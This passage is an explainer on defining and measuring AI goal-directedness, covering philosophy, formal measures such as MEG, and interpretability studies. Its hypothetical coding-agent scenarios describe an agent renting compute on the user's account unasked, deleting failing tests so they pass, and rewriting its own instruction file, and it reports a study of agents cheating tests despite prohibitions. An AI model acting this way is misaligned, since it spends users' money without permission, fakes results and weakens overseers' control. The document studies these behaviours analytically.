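# What it means for an AI system to choose or revise its own goals: working definitions in safety research

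## Five things "choosing its own goals" can mean

One of the oldest worries in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, is that a system might come to pursue goals that nobody gave it. People describe this by saying that the system "chooses its own goals", "changes its goals" or "develops goals of its own". These phrases cover events with quite different causes, and a precaution against one may not prevent another. Researchers have therefore proposed working definitions, some of which are mathematical and others tests that an experimenter can run. All of them draw on a few concepts from philosophy and decision theory, and on facts about how present AI agents work.

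### Goals, means and policies

A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about. Each working definition makes the vague word "organised" precise differently.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) distinguishes final goals, which a system pursues for their own sake, from instrumental subgoals, which it adopts because reaching them helps with another goal. Bostrom's example of an instrumental subgoal is filing a tax return. Hardly anyone cares about the form itself, but failing to send it causes trouble that gets in the way of nearly everything else a person wants. Final goals need not be sensible. An artificial agent's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

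The distinction between subgoals and final goals matters most when goals change. Bostrom notes that an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns more. But it has a reason to resist changes to its final goals, because a later version of itself with different final goals would stop working towards the present ones. So "the agent changed its goals" can mean that it revised its subgoals, which is routine, or that its final goals changed, which is much stranger.

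Two more terms come from decision theory. A policy is the rule by which a system picks an action from what it has observed. For a thermostat set to 20 degrees the whole policy fits in a line: if the reading is below 20, boiler on; otherwise, boiler off. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that an observer takes the system to prefer. For the thermostat one might write u = −|T − 20|, where T is the room's temperature: zero at 20 degrees, and one lower for every degree of error. The textbook rational agent, having observed a history h, picks the action

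$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a, h)\, u(o)$$

That is, for each available action a, it averages the utility of the possible outcomes o, weighted by probability, and takes the action with the highest average.

The thermostat doesn't do this computation. It has a policy, and somebody else supplies the utility function as a description of its behaviour. For any behaviour, one can write a utility function that gives 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else, so merely saying that a system "maximises a utility function" rules nothing out. Much of the work on formal measures of goal-directedness, the degree to which a system acts as something pursuing a goal would act, is an attempt to avoid this problem.

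### Dennett's three stances

An older answer comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do.

In the physical stance, one predicts a thing's behavior from its material make-up and the laws of physics. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. In the design stance, one ignores the physics and assumes the thing will work as designed. Anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at the dial, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If the clock were pumped full of liquid helium, Dennett notes, one would have to return to the physical stance. In the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predicts that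 it will act on those beliefs to further those wants.

All three stances work on a thermostat. Physically, a metal strip bends as it cools until it closes a circuit. By design, the device turns the boiler on when the room falls below the setting. On the intentional stance, it wants the room at 20 degrees, believes the room is colder, and acts accordingly. All three give the same prediction, so the thermostat is a minimal example of a thing with goals, and Dennett treats it as one. The same mechanism, wired to a different sensor and switch, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so even "it believes the room is cold" assumes a good deal about the device. As the device gains the ability to see occupants shivering, the knowledge that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to shop around for fuel, fewer and fewer other interpretations fit.

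The obvious objection to the intentional stance is that it works on everything. Dennett raises it himself, using a lectern as his example. If we suppose that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett replies that the beliefs and desires did not help us predict this, since we already knew what the lectern would do and made up a psychology to match. With people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance gives predictions that are often impractical to get any other way. An observer is free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

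Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests that attributing a goal adds something when it unifies behavior that no single mechanism explains. An animal looks for food in many ways, and different sights and smells set off different movements. No single chemical explanation covers all of those movements and only those, but "it wants food" does. In a thermostat, one strip of metal explains every case, so attributing a goal adds no further unity.

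Dennett goes further and holds that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs. Safety researchers can use his method without accepting that claim. They can also keep in mind Bostrom's warning that people say things like "My car really didn't want to start this morning" even where there is no reason to expect human-like drives. Researchers can use the stance to establish that a system behaves as if it had some goal. Engineers also care about which part of the system is responsible and how that part came to be as it is, and the stance leaves those questions open.

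### Where an agent's goals could reside

The systems at issue today are mostly language-model agents. A language model is a program that has learned to continue text, and what it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the model as a function that maps tokens (short pieces of text) to tokens and keeps nothing from one call to the next. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, memory and instructions so that it can carry out tasks. The surrounding software, or harness, sends the model some text, reads the reply, carries out the action it names (such as running a command or editing a file), adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

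A goal could reside in the model's weights as a result of training. It would be a disposition rather than a written instruction such as "get the tests to pass", and it would show only in what the model does across many situations. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) makes the related complaint that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, embeds know-how in the weights without making it open to inspection.

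The goal could also be in the instructions. The main ones form the system prompt, which, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains, the agent software places before the text at every call. The prompt for OpenAI's coding agent Codex contains several hundred lines of operating rules, including rules for planning and editing.

The model's working context is everything else it receives: the task, the plan so far, the commands it has run and their results. Since each call is independent of the last, the context has to include any work in progress, and *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) lists current goals and subgoals among its possible contents. The record of a long session grows while the maximum length stays fixed, so the harness must keep dropping or condensing text, and a goal that appears only in that text can be lost.

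In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find this arrangement reassuring. An agent of this type keeps its aims in files of ordinary sentences, which the harness makes function as its desires, so people can learn what the agent is after by reading the files. They give two main reasons for discounting the worry that the underlying model might have goals of its own and steer the agent towards them. The first is that nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent. This is now out of date, since the Codex prompt opens by stating that GPT-5 is "running as a coding agent" on a user's computer. The second is that the weights do not change while the agent runs, so a long-term scheme would need notes in the agent's memory, where people could find them. This reason is stronger, but it applies only to schemes, because a habit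 already in the weights needs no notes.

That second reason rests on the difference between training a model, which adjusts its weights, and running it, which changes only the text. If an agent's behaviour shifts during a run, the cause is new text acting on old weights, and any disposition in the weights was there before the run began. Engineers usually build agents this way, but they could build them differently. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), a widely used scheme for classifying such systems, allows for agents that fine-tune their own models. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (November 2026) described a system for robots that responds, while planning, to mismatches between what it learned and what it encounters.

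### One night, five events

A developer has a software project with failing tests, which are small programs that check whether the main program does what it should. Before going home, the developer tells a coding agent to get the tests passing by morning. Here are five ways the night could go.

In case A, the full set of tests takes hours on the machine provided. The agent works out that it will not finish in time, so it decides to get more computing time, which nobody had mentioned, and rents extra machines on the developer's account.

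In case B the agent cannot fix the program, so it deletes the failing tests. The habit comes from training, where an automatic grader rewarded the model whenever the tests passed, however it got them to pass. Developers have complained of similar behaviour. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* tested for it by giving four leading models a simple sorting task in 24 scenarios, which varied the difficulty, the threats and the prohibitions in the prompt. When the task was impossible, the agents often cheated the tests, even where the prompt expressly forbade it, and often acknowledged that they were cheating. That they cheated despite the prohibition suggests the cheating came from the weights rather than the prompt, although the threats in some prompts may have contributed.

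In Case C, the agent drifts away from its task gradually, without dropping it at any one step. While reading the code, it renames a confusing variable. It renames another, then reformats a file, and by four o'clock it is tidying folders that have nothing to do with the tests. By then, most of its context is about tidying, and *Context Compaction Theory* notes that models reason less well as their context gets longer.

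In case D the agent, without being asked, rewrites the line in its own instruction file that states its purpose, and the next session starts from the new wording. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, the user writes the instruction file and the agent keeps separate notes for itself, but the agent can also draft or improve the instruction file when the user asks. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* treats changes to an agent's own code and prompts as a form of learning, and warns that rewriting an agent's procedures is much riskier than adding to its stock of facts, partly because the agent could subvert what its designers intended.

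In case E the agent starts a project that nobody requested, such as a website that displays the program's results. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) studied a milder case. Its experiment required models to choose their own goals in a learning task, whereas the developer's instruction in case E did not ask for a choice of goal. The models chose differently from people. When the experimenters cut the context from 188 trials to as few as 12, most models got worse at reaching their goals, but their pattern of choosing goals hardly changed. This suggests that the pattern depends more on the weights than on the record of the session.

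| Case | What is new by morning | Where the change or its source lies | What has become of the assigned task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A subgoal: more computing time | Working context | The agent is still working on it |
| B | Missing tests | Weights, since before the night began | Done to the letter, and useless |
| C | A great deal of tidy code | Working context, bit by bit | It has faded |
| D | A different instruction file | Instructions, by the agent's own edit | Open to replacement at the next session |
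| E | An unrequested project | Weights or context; the event alone does not settle it | Finished, shelved or running alongside |

The developer could say "It decided for itself what to work on" in any of these five cases, and colleagues would find the description natural. But they would not know from that alone whether to cap the agent's spending, complain to the company that trained the model, start shorter sessions or lock a file.

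A definition has to be more selective than that. If an agent chooses its own goal whenever it pursues something its instructions do not mention, cases A, C and E count. B is hard to classify, because passing tests are exactly what the developer asked for. If the agent must instead have stopped serving the task it was given, A no longer counts, and E depends on whether the agent finished the tests first. The choice between these definitions depends on which harm one fears, and so on threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an AI system could come to cause serious harm.

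A definition might also require that the agent's own action change what governs its later behaviour. Case D seems to meet this requirement, but case A may meet it too. A model with no lasting state depends on its context for everything it does next, so every line an agent adds to its plan changes its later behaviour, and the rented machines in case A may have begun as such a line. To count D and exclude A, the definition must specify which text is part of the agent and which only records its work. The software does little to separate the two. Claude Code loads both the user's instruction file and the agent's own notes at the start of every session, and treats both as context that the model may or may not follow.

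## Measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal

Any behaviour fits some utility function, so a good fit is evidence of a goal only if it explains the behaviour better than a rival explanation does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's stances into a calculation in which an observer considers two kinds of explanation for what a system does. A "device" explanation is a table that lists an output for every input. Under an "agent" explanation, the system has a goal and does whatever serves it best, apart from occasional mistakes. The observer calculates how probable the behaviour would be under each kind of explanation and compares the results.

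A falling stone is poorly described as an agent, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola rather than some other path. Newton's laws predict the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its rule takes about as few words to state as its goal. The Go program AlphaGo contained a network that could play at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network is an enormous list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes one line.

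Let $M_g$ be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agent explanations, and $M_d$ the same average over the devices. If the observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Averaging prevents a made-up explanation from being favoured just because it fits. For almost any behaviour, some table will reproduce it, but there are so many tables that each starts with very little probability, so a lucky fit adds little to the average.

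To test this, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices reacted only to the triangle's last move and the kind of square in front of it, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ different tables of reactions. The agents had four possible goals, one per balloon. The numbers below are negative logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower number means a better fit.

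| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then off to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Random moves, for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with 92% probability |

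The magenta balloon's gap of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1. The slow walk to the blue balloon still counts as agent behavior, because the balloon is hard to reach and a system following a table of reactions would rarely get there.

The wall-follower is a less convincing case. One might say that it wants to avoid walls, and Orseau and colleagues reply that a simple reaction explains its path better. But all four candidate goals were balloons, so "avoid walls" was never tested as a goal. The result therefore depends partly on which goals the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and call the resulting probability subjective, because it reflects what the observer already knows and how well the observer can apply each kind of explanation.

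The path that changes direction is the most relevant to changing goals. The figure of 30.3 comes from a model in which the agent may switch goals, with a probability that shrinks over time. If the observer assumes a single fixed goal, the agent explanation scores 92.1, worse than the device explanation. An observer who rules out goal changes can therefore mistake an agent that changed its goal for a system that never had one.

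### A score against chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree and replaces the tables of reactions with a simpler baseline, random guessing. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better the hypothesis "this system is pursuing that goal" predicts the system's choices than random guessing does. The paper's running example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end.

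The calculation begins with a causal model, a diagram of which variables influence which. In this example, the cheese's position influences the mouse's move, and the two together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. The next step is to hypothesize a goal for the mouse, expressed here as a utility function that equals +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

The hypothesis does not yet predict anything, since a mouse might pursue cheese well or badly. So for each average utility that some policy could achieve, MEG takes the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the least predictable one, among all those that achieve it. Suppose the mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time. It might succeed every time on the left and 60% of the time on the right, but that would be an extra regularity which "it pursues cheese, fairly competently" gives no reason to expect. The least-assuming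 policy succeeds 80% of the time on both sides. For a single choice, all these policies have the form

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, E[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, E[U \mid d', s]}}$$

where s is the situation, d the move and E[U | d, s] the expected utility of that move. The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 the policy is random, as β grows it picks the best move ever more reliably, and with a negative β it favours the worst.

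The last step finds the β whose predictions best match the mouse's actual policy π, and subtracts what random guessing among the n available moves would have achieved:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; E_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

When there are several decisions, their terms add up.

For the mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the matching β satisfies $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}) = 0.8$, so β = log 2. The average log-probability of its moves is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing uniformly between the two moves gives log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. If a mouse always goes towards the cheese, the predictions become perfect as β goes to infinity. Its average log-probability is then 0 and its score is 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves.

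A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a large negative β predicts its behavior perfectly. Avoiding the cheese so reliably takes as much sensitivity to it as finding it does. MacDermott and colleagues note that policies that do worse than chance could be given negative scores, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity. Under that version, a coding agent that reliably sabotaged a job would score as high for that job as one that reliably finished it.

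Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, as it should, because the units of utility are arbitrary. But adding decisions raises the maximum score. A mouse with ten such choices could score up to 6.9, so a score of 3 might mean strong pursuit in a small task and weak pursuit in a large one.

An observer often has no particular goal in mind. In that case one chooses some variables, searches through the utility functions over them and reports the highest MEG. The choice of variables is also how MEG avoids the empty utility function that rewards whatever the system did. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for some utility function over its own actions, so the observer leaves the actions out and asks about their effects. For the same reason, a MEG score for a language model with respect to the text it writes would be uninformative. (A further theorem gives conditions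 under which a means scores at least as high as the end it serves.)

### Scores on a cliff edge

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row in between. On each move, there is a 30% chance that wind also pushes the agent up one square. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for entering the cliff and loses 1 for entering any other square.

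One experiment replaced a growing share of the best policy's moves with random ones. With a tenth of its moves random, the policy scored 2.4 for the goal it was built to pursue. With half random it scored 0.20, and with seven tenths or more it scored almost zero. A search over all utility functions that a small neural network could represent gave 26.1, 2.9 and about 0.1 at the same levels. The scores fall as expected, but the first drop is surprisingly large, since the best policy scored 37.8 in the other experiment, where none of its moves were random. This is probably because the policies MEG uses for comparison make mistakes that lose little reward much more often than mistakes that lose a lot, while a random move is as likely to lead over the cliff as anywhere else. An agent that usually acts very well but is occasionally reckless can therefore get a low score for the goal it is pursuing.

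The other experiment made the goal easier by widening it from one square to two, three and four. The scores were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. The wider goals scored lower even though every policy was optimal, because many policies do well on an easy goal, which makes doing well weaker evidence that the system was pursuing it. The search over utility functions still gave scores between 32 and 36. The optimal policies headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted their moves better than the reward they were optimal for.

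The researchers list several limits. Calculating MEG takes more than a recording of the system, because it requires running other policies in the same environment, and in large environments the computation may be infeasible. If a system is pursuing something that nobody included among the variables, the score will be misleadingly low. For this reason they describe MEG as a measure of the evidence that some variables provide, and add that a system may have goals even when that evidence is lacking.

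MacDermott and colleagues also warn that a score holds only for the situations in which the system acted. The coding agent that deletes failing tests is an example. On projects where it can repair every fault, "make the tests pass" and "make the program work" predict the same actions and get the same score. The two goals predict different actions only on a project that the agent cannot repair. MacDermott and colleagues suggest deliberately changing a system's environment and scoring the system under those changes. They borrow this idea from the adaptation test, which checks whether a system's policy would change if its actions had different effects.

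### The case against an objective measure

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Several of its examples are variations on the mouse, and we can check them using MEG's mathematics. A system provably scores zero on MEG for any goal it cannot affect. If nothing the system does changes the utility, every policy achieves the same average utility. The least predictable policy with that average is the random one, so the best available prediction is a random guess, and the score is zero because it measures improvement over random guessing.

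In Rajcic and Søgaard's first variation, the grid contains no cheese. Wandering about is then as good a way of getting cheese as any other, and they conclude that the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards everything beyond its influence. By the proof, however, the score is zero. They acknowledge this in a footnote but object that zero is also the highest score available in that grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. The scores are equal because they are all zero. The objection would be serious if MEG divided each score by the maximum possible, but it does not. The example does show that a creature can want something it has no way of getting. A mouse that searched the grid for absent cheese would score zero for cheese, and an observer would have to measure its goal-directedness against some other variable, such as the number of squares it had inspected.

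They also replace the mouse with a stone, which cannot move, and concede that MEG may already handle this case. It does, because a stone has only one available action, and the maximum score for one action is log 1, or zero.

In the black hole example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it runs. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether the proof applies depends on how one draws the model. Strictly speaking they are right, because the theorem requires that the diagram contain no path from the mouse's move to the outcome, and a modeller could draw such a path. But the reasoning behind the theorem requires only that every policy have the same expected utility. That is true here with or without the path, so the score is still zero. The score changes only if the observer distinguishes outcomes more finely, such as by the side from which the mouse falls in. A mouse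 that always runs left scores 0.69 for "fall in from the left".

Their strongest objection concerns granularity. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win in under an hour. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, now or later, to eat it or just to have it. Any goal described as a list of conditions can be narrowed by adding another condition, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell whether a system is pursuing the broader goal or the narrower one. The zero-score proof doesn't help distinguish them, because the system can affect both. In CliffWorld, for example, MEG gave the policy built to reach any of four squares a score of 18.9 for the goal its designers had set and 35.4 for a utility function that nobody had written down.

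They also point out that the measure can be hard to compute. When two mice are after the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This limits where people can use the measure, but that doesn't make it less objective.

How far the sceptical conclusion holds depends on what "objective" means. Once an observer has fixed the variables and the candidate utility functions, anyone else can recalculate MEG, and a mouse that ignores the cheese will not score highly for pursuing it, whatever the observer prefers. To that extent, the measure is as objective as Dennett takes the success of the intentional stance to be. But nobody has a neutral way to choose the variables. Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures as tools, provided that users state the assumptions. They propose watching how agents behave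 in realistic simulations instead of looking for goals, though they admit that simulations designed around current uses of AI may not resemble future ones.

### Effort relative to ability

MEG also runs effort and ability together. The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time may not care much for cheese, or it may have a poor nose. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by defining goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's available resources and capabilities for a given goal. Let R be the system's average performance, R₀ the performance of random actions, and R* the best performance possible for a system with those abilities. Then

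$$GD = \frac{R - R_0}{R^* - R_0}$$

A system scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities, even if it does the task poorly, and 0 if it behaves randomly. A score above 1 means the tester underestimated the system's abilities.

In one of their tasks, a model must sort blocks into two towers so that the lower tower is as high as possible. In one logged run, the blocks measured 9.35, 7.91 and 6.39 centimetres. There are three ways to divide them, giving a lower tower of 9.35, 7.91 or 6.39, so a random choice averages 7.88. A model that finds the best division half the time and the second best otherwise would average 8.63. If it is capable of finding the best one every time, its score is its gain over random choice divided by the gain it is capable of: (8.63 − 7.88) / (9.35 − 7.88), or 0.51. If tests show instead that it can think of only two of the three divisions, chosen at random, the best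 it can average is 8.87. The same performance then scores 0.76, because it is closer to the best the model can do.

The formula doesn't work for goals that a system can't influence. In the grid without cheese, random, actual and best possible performance are all the same, so the ratio is zero divided by zero. Rajcic and Søgaard had hoped this approach might resolve the odd cases they found in MEG, but here it is undefined, while MEG at least gives zero.

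The hard part is finding R*. To estimate it, Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that split into subtasks, tested each model on the subtasks alone, and then simulated how well a model with those error rates would do if it applied the same skill throughout. All the tasks involve three to five blocks. In the first, the model measures the blocks as often as it likes with a tool that is typically off by about 10%, then has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The second, a two-tower puzzle, tests willingness to think. The third adds the building work, with a 20% chance that an action goes wrong and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The fourth combines everything.

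None of the eight models fully used its abilities on the measuring task or the combined task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the result is uncertain for them. The most common failure was taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

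Long conversations can degrade a model's performance, which could explain the shortfall on the full task. To test this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the undivided task, so length was not the main cause. They also kept roughly the same ranking across all four tasks, which suggests a lasting trait, though it has been tested only on block-stacking tasks. Encouragement had a modest effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it still performed far below its ability.

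The test assumes that a model makes a full effort on the subtasks. If it slacks on those too, the test underestimates its abilities and overstates its goal-directedness. The ratio also measures only how strongly a model pursues the goal in the prompt, so a model with a low score may still be strongly pursuing another goal. For example, developers may have trained the models to finish promptly or to keep their answers short, and a model that skips measurements may be pursuing those aims very effectively.

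Everitt and colleagues queried these models in March and April 2025, and newer generations have since replaced them. The study also left out models that reason at length before answering, because those kept inventing the environment's replies. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) gave writing and translation tasks to seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They did not calculate the ratio, but they tested the same suspicion about effort by adding an appeal for special effort to the prompt. A blind panel of language models preferred the texts written with the appeal 77% of the time, excluding ties, and the effect was clear in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. So these models, too, do less than their best by default. Some of the gain may be due to length, since the appeals produced longer texts, which the judges tended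 to favour.

They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The choices were consistent enough that a utility function fitted to some of them predicted 94% of the rest. Then they told the model that if its text won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked high, or one it had ranked low. The texts written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, indistinguishable from chance. The models did not simply ignore the prize, because their writing got worse when it would fund a harmful cause. This result matters for every method that fits utility functions to behaviour, because it shows that such a function can accurately predict a system's choices in one setting and fail to predict its effort in another.

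### Looking inside the model

If behaviour in one setting is a poor guide to behaviour in another, one alternative is to look for the goal inside the system. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) took a step in this direction. It compares policies made by picking every action at random with policies that are optimal for a randomly generated reward function. A policy is goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely than the first to produce it. If a trained classifier gives the second method a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. A stricter version puts rewards in only a few states, because reaching a distant, isolated reward takes foresight. In artificial environments with ten states, the best clue to how a policy was made was whether it ever stayed in the same state, since policies optimised for rewards tended to keep moving.

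For language models, they used sparse corrections as a substitute for rare rewards. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on school mathematics problems, correcting some copies on every token of the answer and others on a single random token. They then trained a classifier to tell the copies apart by their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The classifier also worked on copies fine-tuned with a different set of problems, with over 70% accuracy for those corrected on every token. The training method clearly leaves a trace in the activations, but the experiment does not show that this trace is goal-directedness. The link between correcting one token per answer and far-sighted pursuit of a goal is only an analogy, and the experiment did not test whether the sparsely corrected copies pursued any goal more strongly than the others did.

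*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined both kinds of evidence. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate mazes written as text. Its moves got worse as the mazes grew larger and denser, but rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference, which suggests it was responding to the task and not to quirks of layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and got through every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves went towards the key. The researchers suspect it learned to associate keys with progress during training, since keys usually mean progress in games.

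They then trained a second network to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. It identified about 70% of the squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal roughly where they were. Using this reconstruction as a stand-in for the model's beliefs, they rechecked the moves that were wrong in the real maze. On average, 58% of those moves would have been right in the reconstructed maze. A behavioural measure would count all of them against the agent, but on this reading many were sensible given the agent's inaccurate beliefs about the maze.

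That reading needs some caution because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal, so a faulty map will make some mistakes look correct by chance. Overall, the model's moves also fit the real maze better than the reconstructed one, which is odd if the reconstruction matches the model's internal map. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurred location to a single square. The fit did improve when they allowed several candidate squares, but more candidates make more moves count as correct anyway. They also could not establish that the map drives behaviour. Overwriting activations changed the model's moves only when they did it in all layers at once.

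*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence of causation, but in a narrower setting. The researchers looked for an internal state that forms before an action, allows for different ways of carrying it out, and lasts until it is complete. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B lists of small programming jobs, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier text to the current position, whose combined output encoded the next job. Three tokens before the model began writing the code for that job, they could turn this output into a correct English description more than 90% of the time. When they transplanted the output into a half-written program in a different language, C++, the model wrote C++ code for the transplanted job in 96% of cases. Another language model judged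 the matches and gave credit for partial ones, so these figures are somewhat generous.

The pattern persists while the model writes the code, but the model doesn't seem to store it. According to the researchers, the model repeatedly rereads the task in the prompt, compares it with the code written so far and works out what remains. In this experiment, then, the goal is in the prompt, and the weights let the model look it up.

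These results weaken one of the sceptics' arguments. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and found that no classifier could identify from the weights which task a network had learned. They infer that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different arrangements of weights can serve the same goal. But their classifiers used raw weights, while the successful studies used activations recorded during a task, and each of those studies built its reader for a single base model. Whether a reader built for one model would work on a very different one is still unknown. Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal can depend partly on a system's surroundings, which none of these experiments address. A mouse might look for cheese while detecting only something yellow. Its goal would then depend partly on what the yellow things around it happen to be, so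 a complete scan of the mouse would not be enough to identify the goal.

### Behaviour or structure

These studies reflect a dispute over what goal-directedness is. On the behavioural view, people want to know an AI system's goals in order to predict what it will do. Two systems that would act identically in every possible situation are equally dangerous and should get the same score, even if one plans and the other looks up its answers in an astronomically large table. Internal structure may still be the most practical source of evidence about behaviour, just as source code is for an ordinary program.

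Supporters of a structural definition reply that nobody has a record of behaviour in every possible situation. AlphaGo with its search and AlphaGo's network alone both play strong Go, and an observer might struggle to tell them apart from a few games. Knowing that only one examines possible continuations helps to predict how each will handle an unfamiliar position. Some structural definitions also require a "goal slot", a place where the system holds the objective it optimises, though Xu and Rivera report doubts that anyone could find one in a neural network. The Qwen experiment suggests another difficulty, since a search for one stored, lasting goal could miss a goal that the model rebuilds at every step.

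The two sides differ less in practice than in principle. MacDermott and colleagues use a behavioural measure, but they expect that reading a network's internal algorithm could show which variables to measure and which apparent goals would persist if circumstances changed. They consider that research too immature to rely on. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes intervening on the system to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from mechanisms that store and stabilise it. The transplant into C++ did roughly this for one short-lived subgoal.

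None of these quantities depends on who chose the goal. MEG is computed from a policy and a utility function, so two coding agents with the same policy get the same score even if a user assigned the goal to one and the other set it for itself. The switching model in Orseau and colleagues can show roughly when a triangle switched from one balloon to another, but it treats the switch as a chance event and doesn't represent its cause. The ratio in Everitt and colleagues covers only the goal in the prompt, so an agent that ignored the failing tests and spent all night building a website of its own could score zero, the same as an agent that pressed keys at random.

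## Detecting agents by whether they would adapt

All of these scores are based on what a system actually does, and a system can do the ideal thing by accident. A rock of exactly the right size blocks a pipe as well as any valve. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this rock as a counterexample to definitions based only on behaviour, including the agent-or-device comparison of Orseau and colleagues. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm qualifies because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock doesn't qualify because it would stay the same size if someone widened the pipe, and water would run past it.

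Kenton and colleagues see a second weakness in the older comparison. When a system makes a single choice between left and right, one word can describe its behaviour, so describing it by a goal is no shorter. But the system's policy can still change when its environment does, and an experimenter can test whether it would.

### From experiments to a labelled graph

Like MEG, the check relies on a causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Experimenters find the arrows by intervening, or setting a variable themselves instead of leaving it to its usual causes. Turning a barometer's needle by hand doesn't change the weather, so no arrow runs from the needle to the weather.

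In the worked example, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. It reaches the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The graph's two arrows show that the mouse's choice affects its position and that its position affects whether it gets the cheese.

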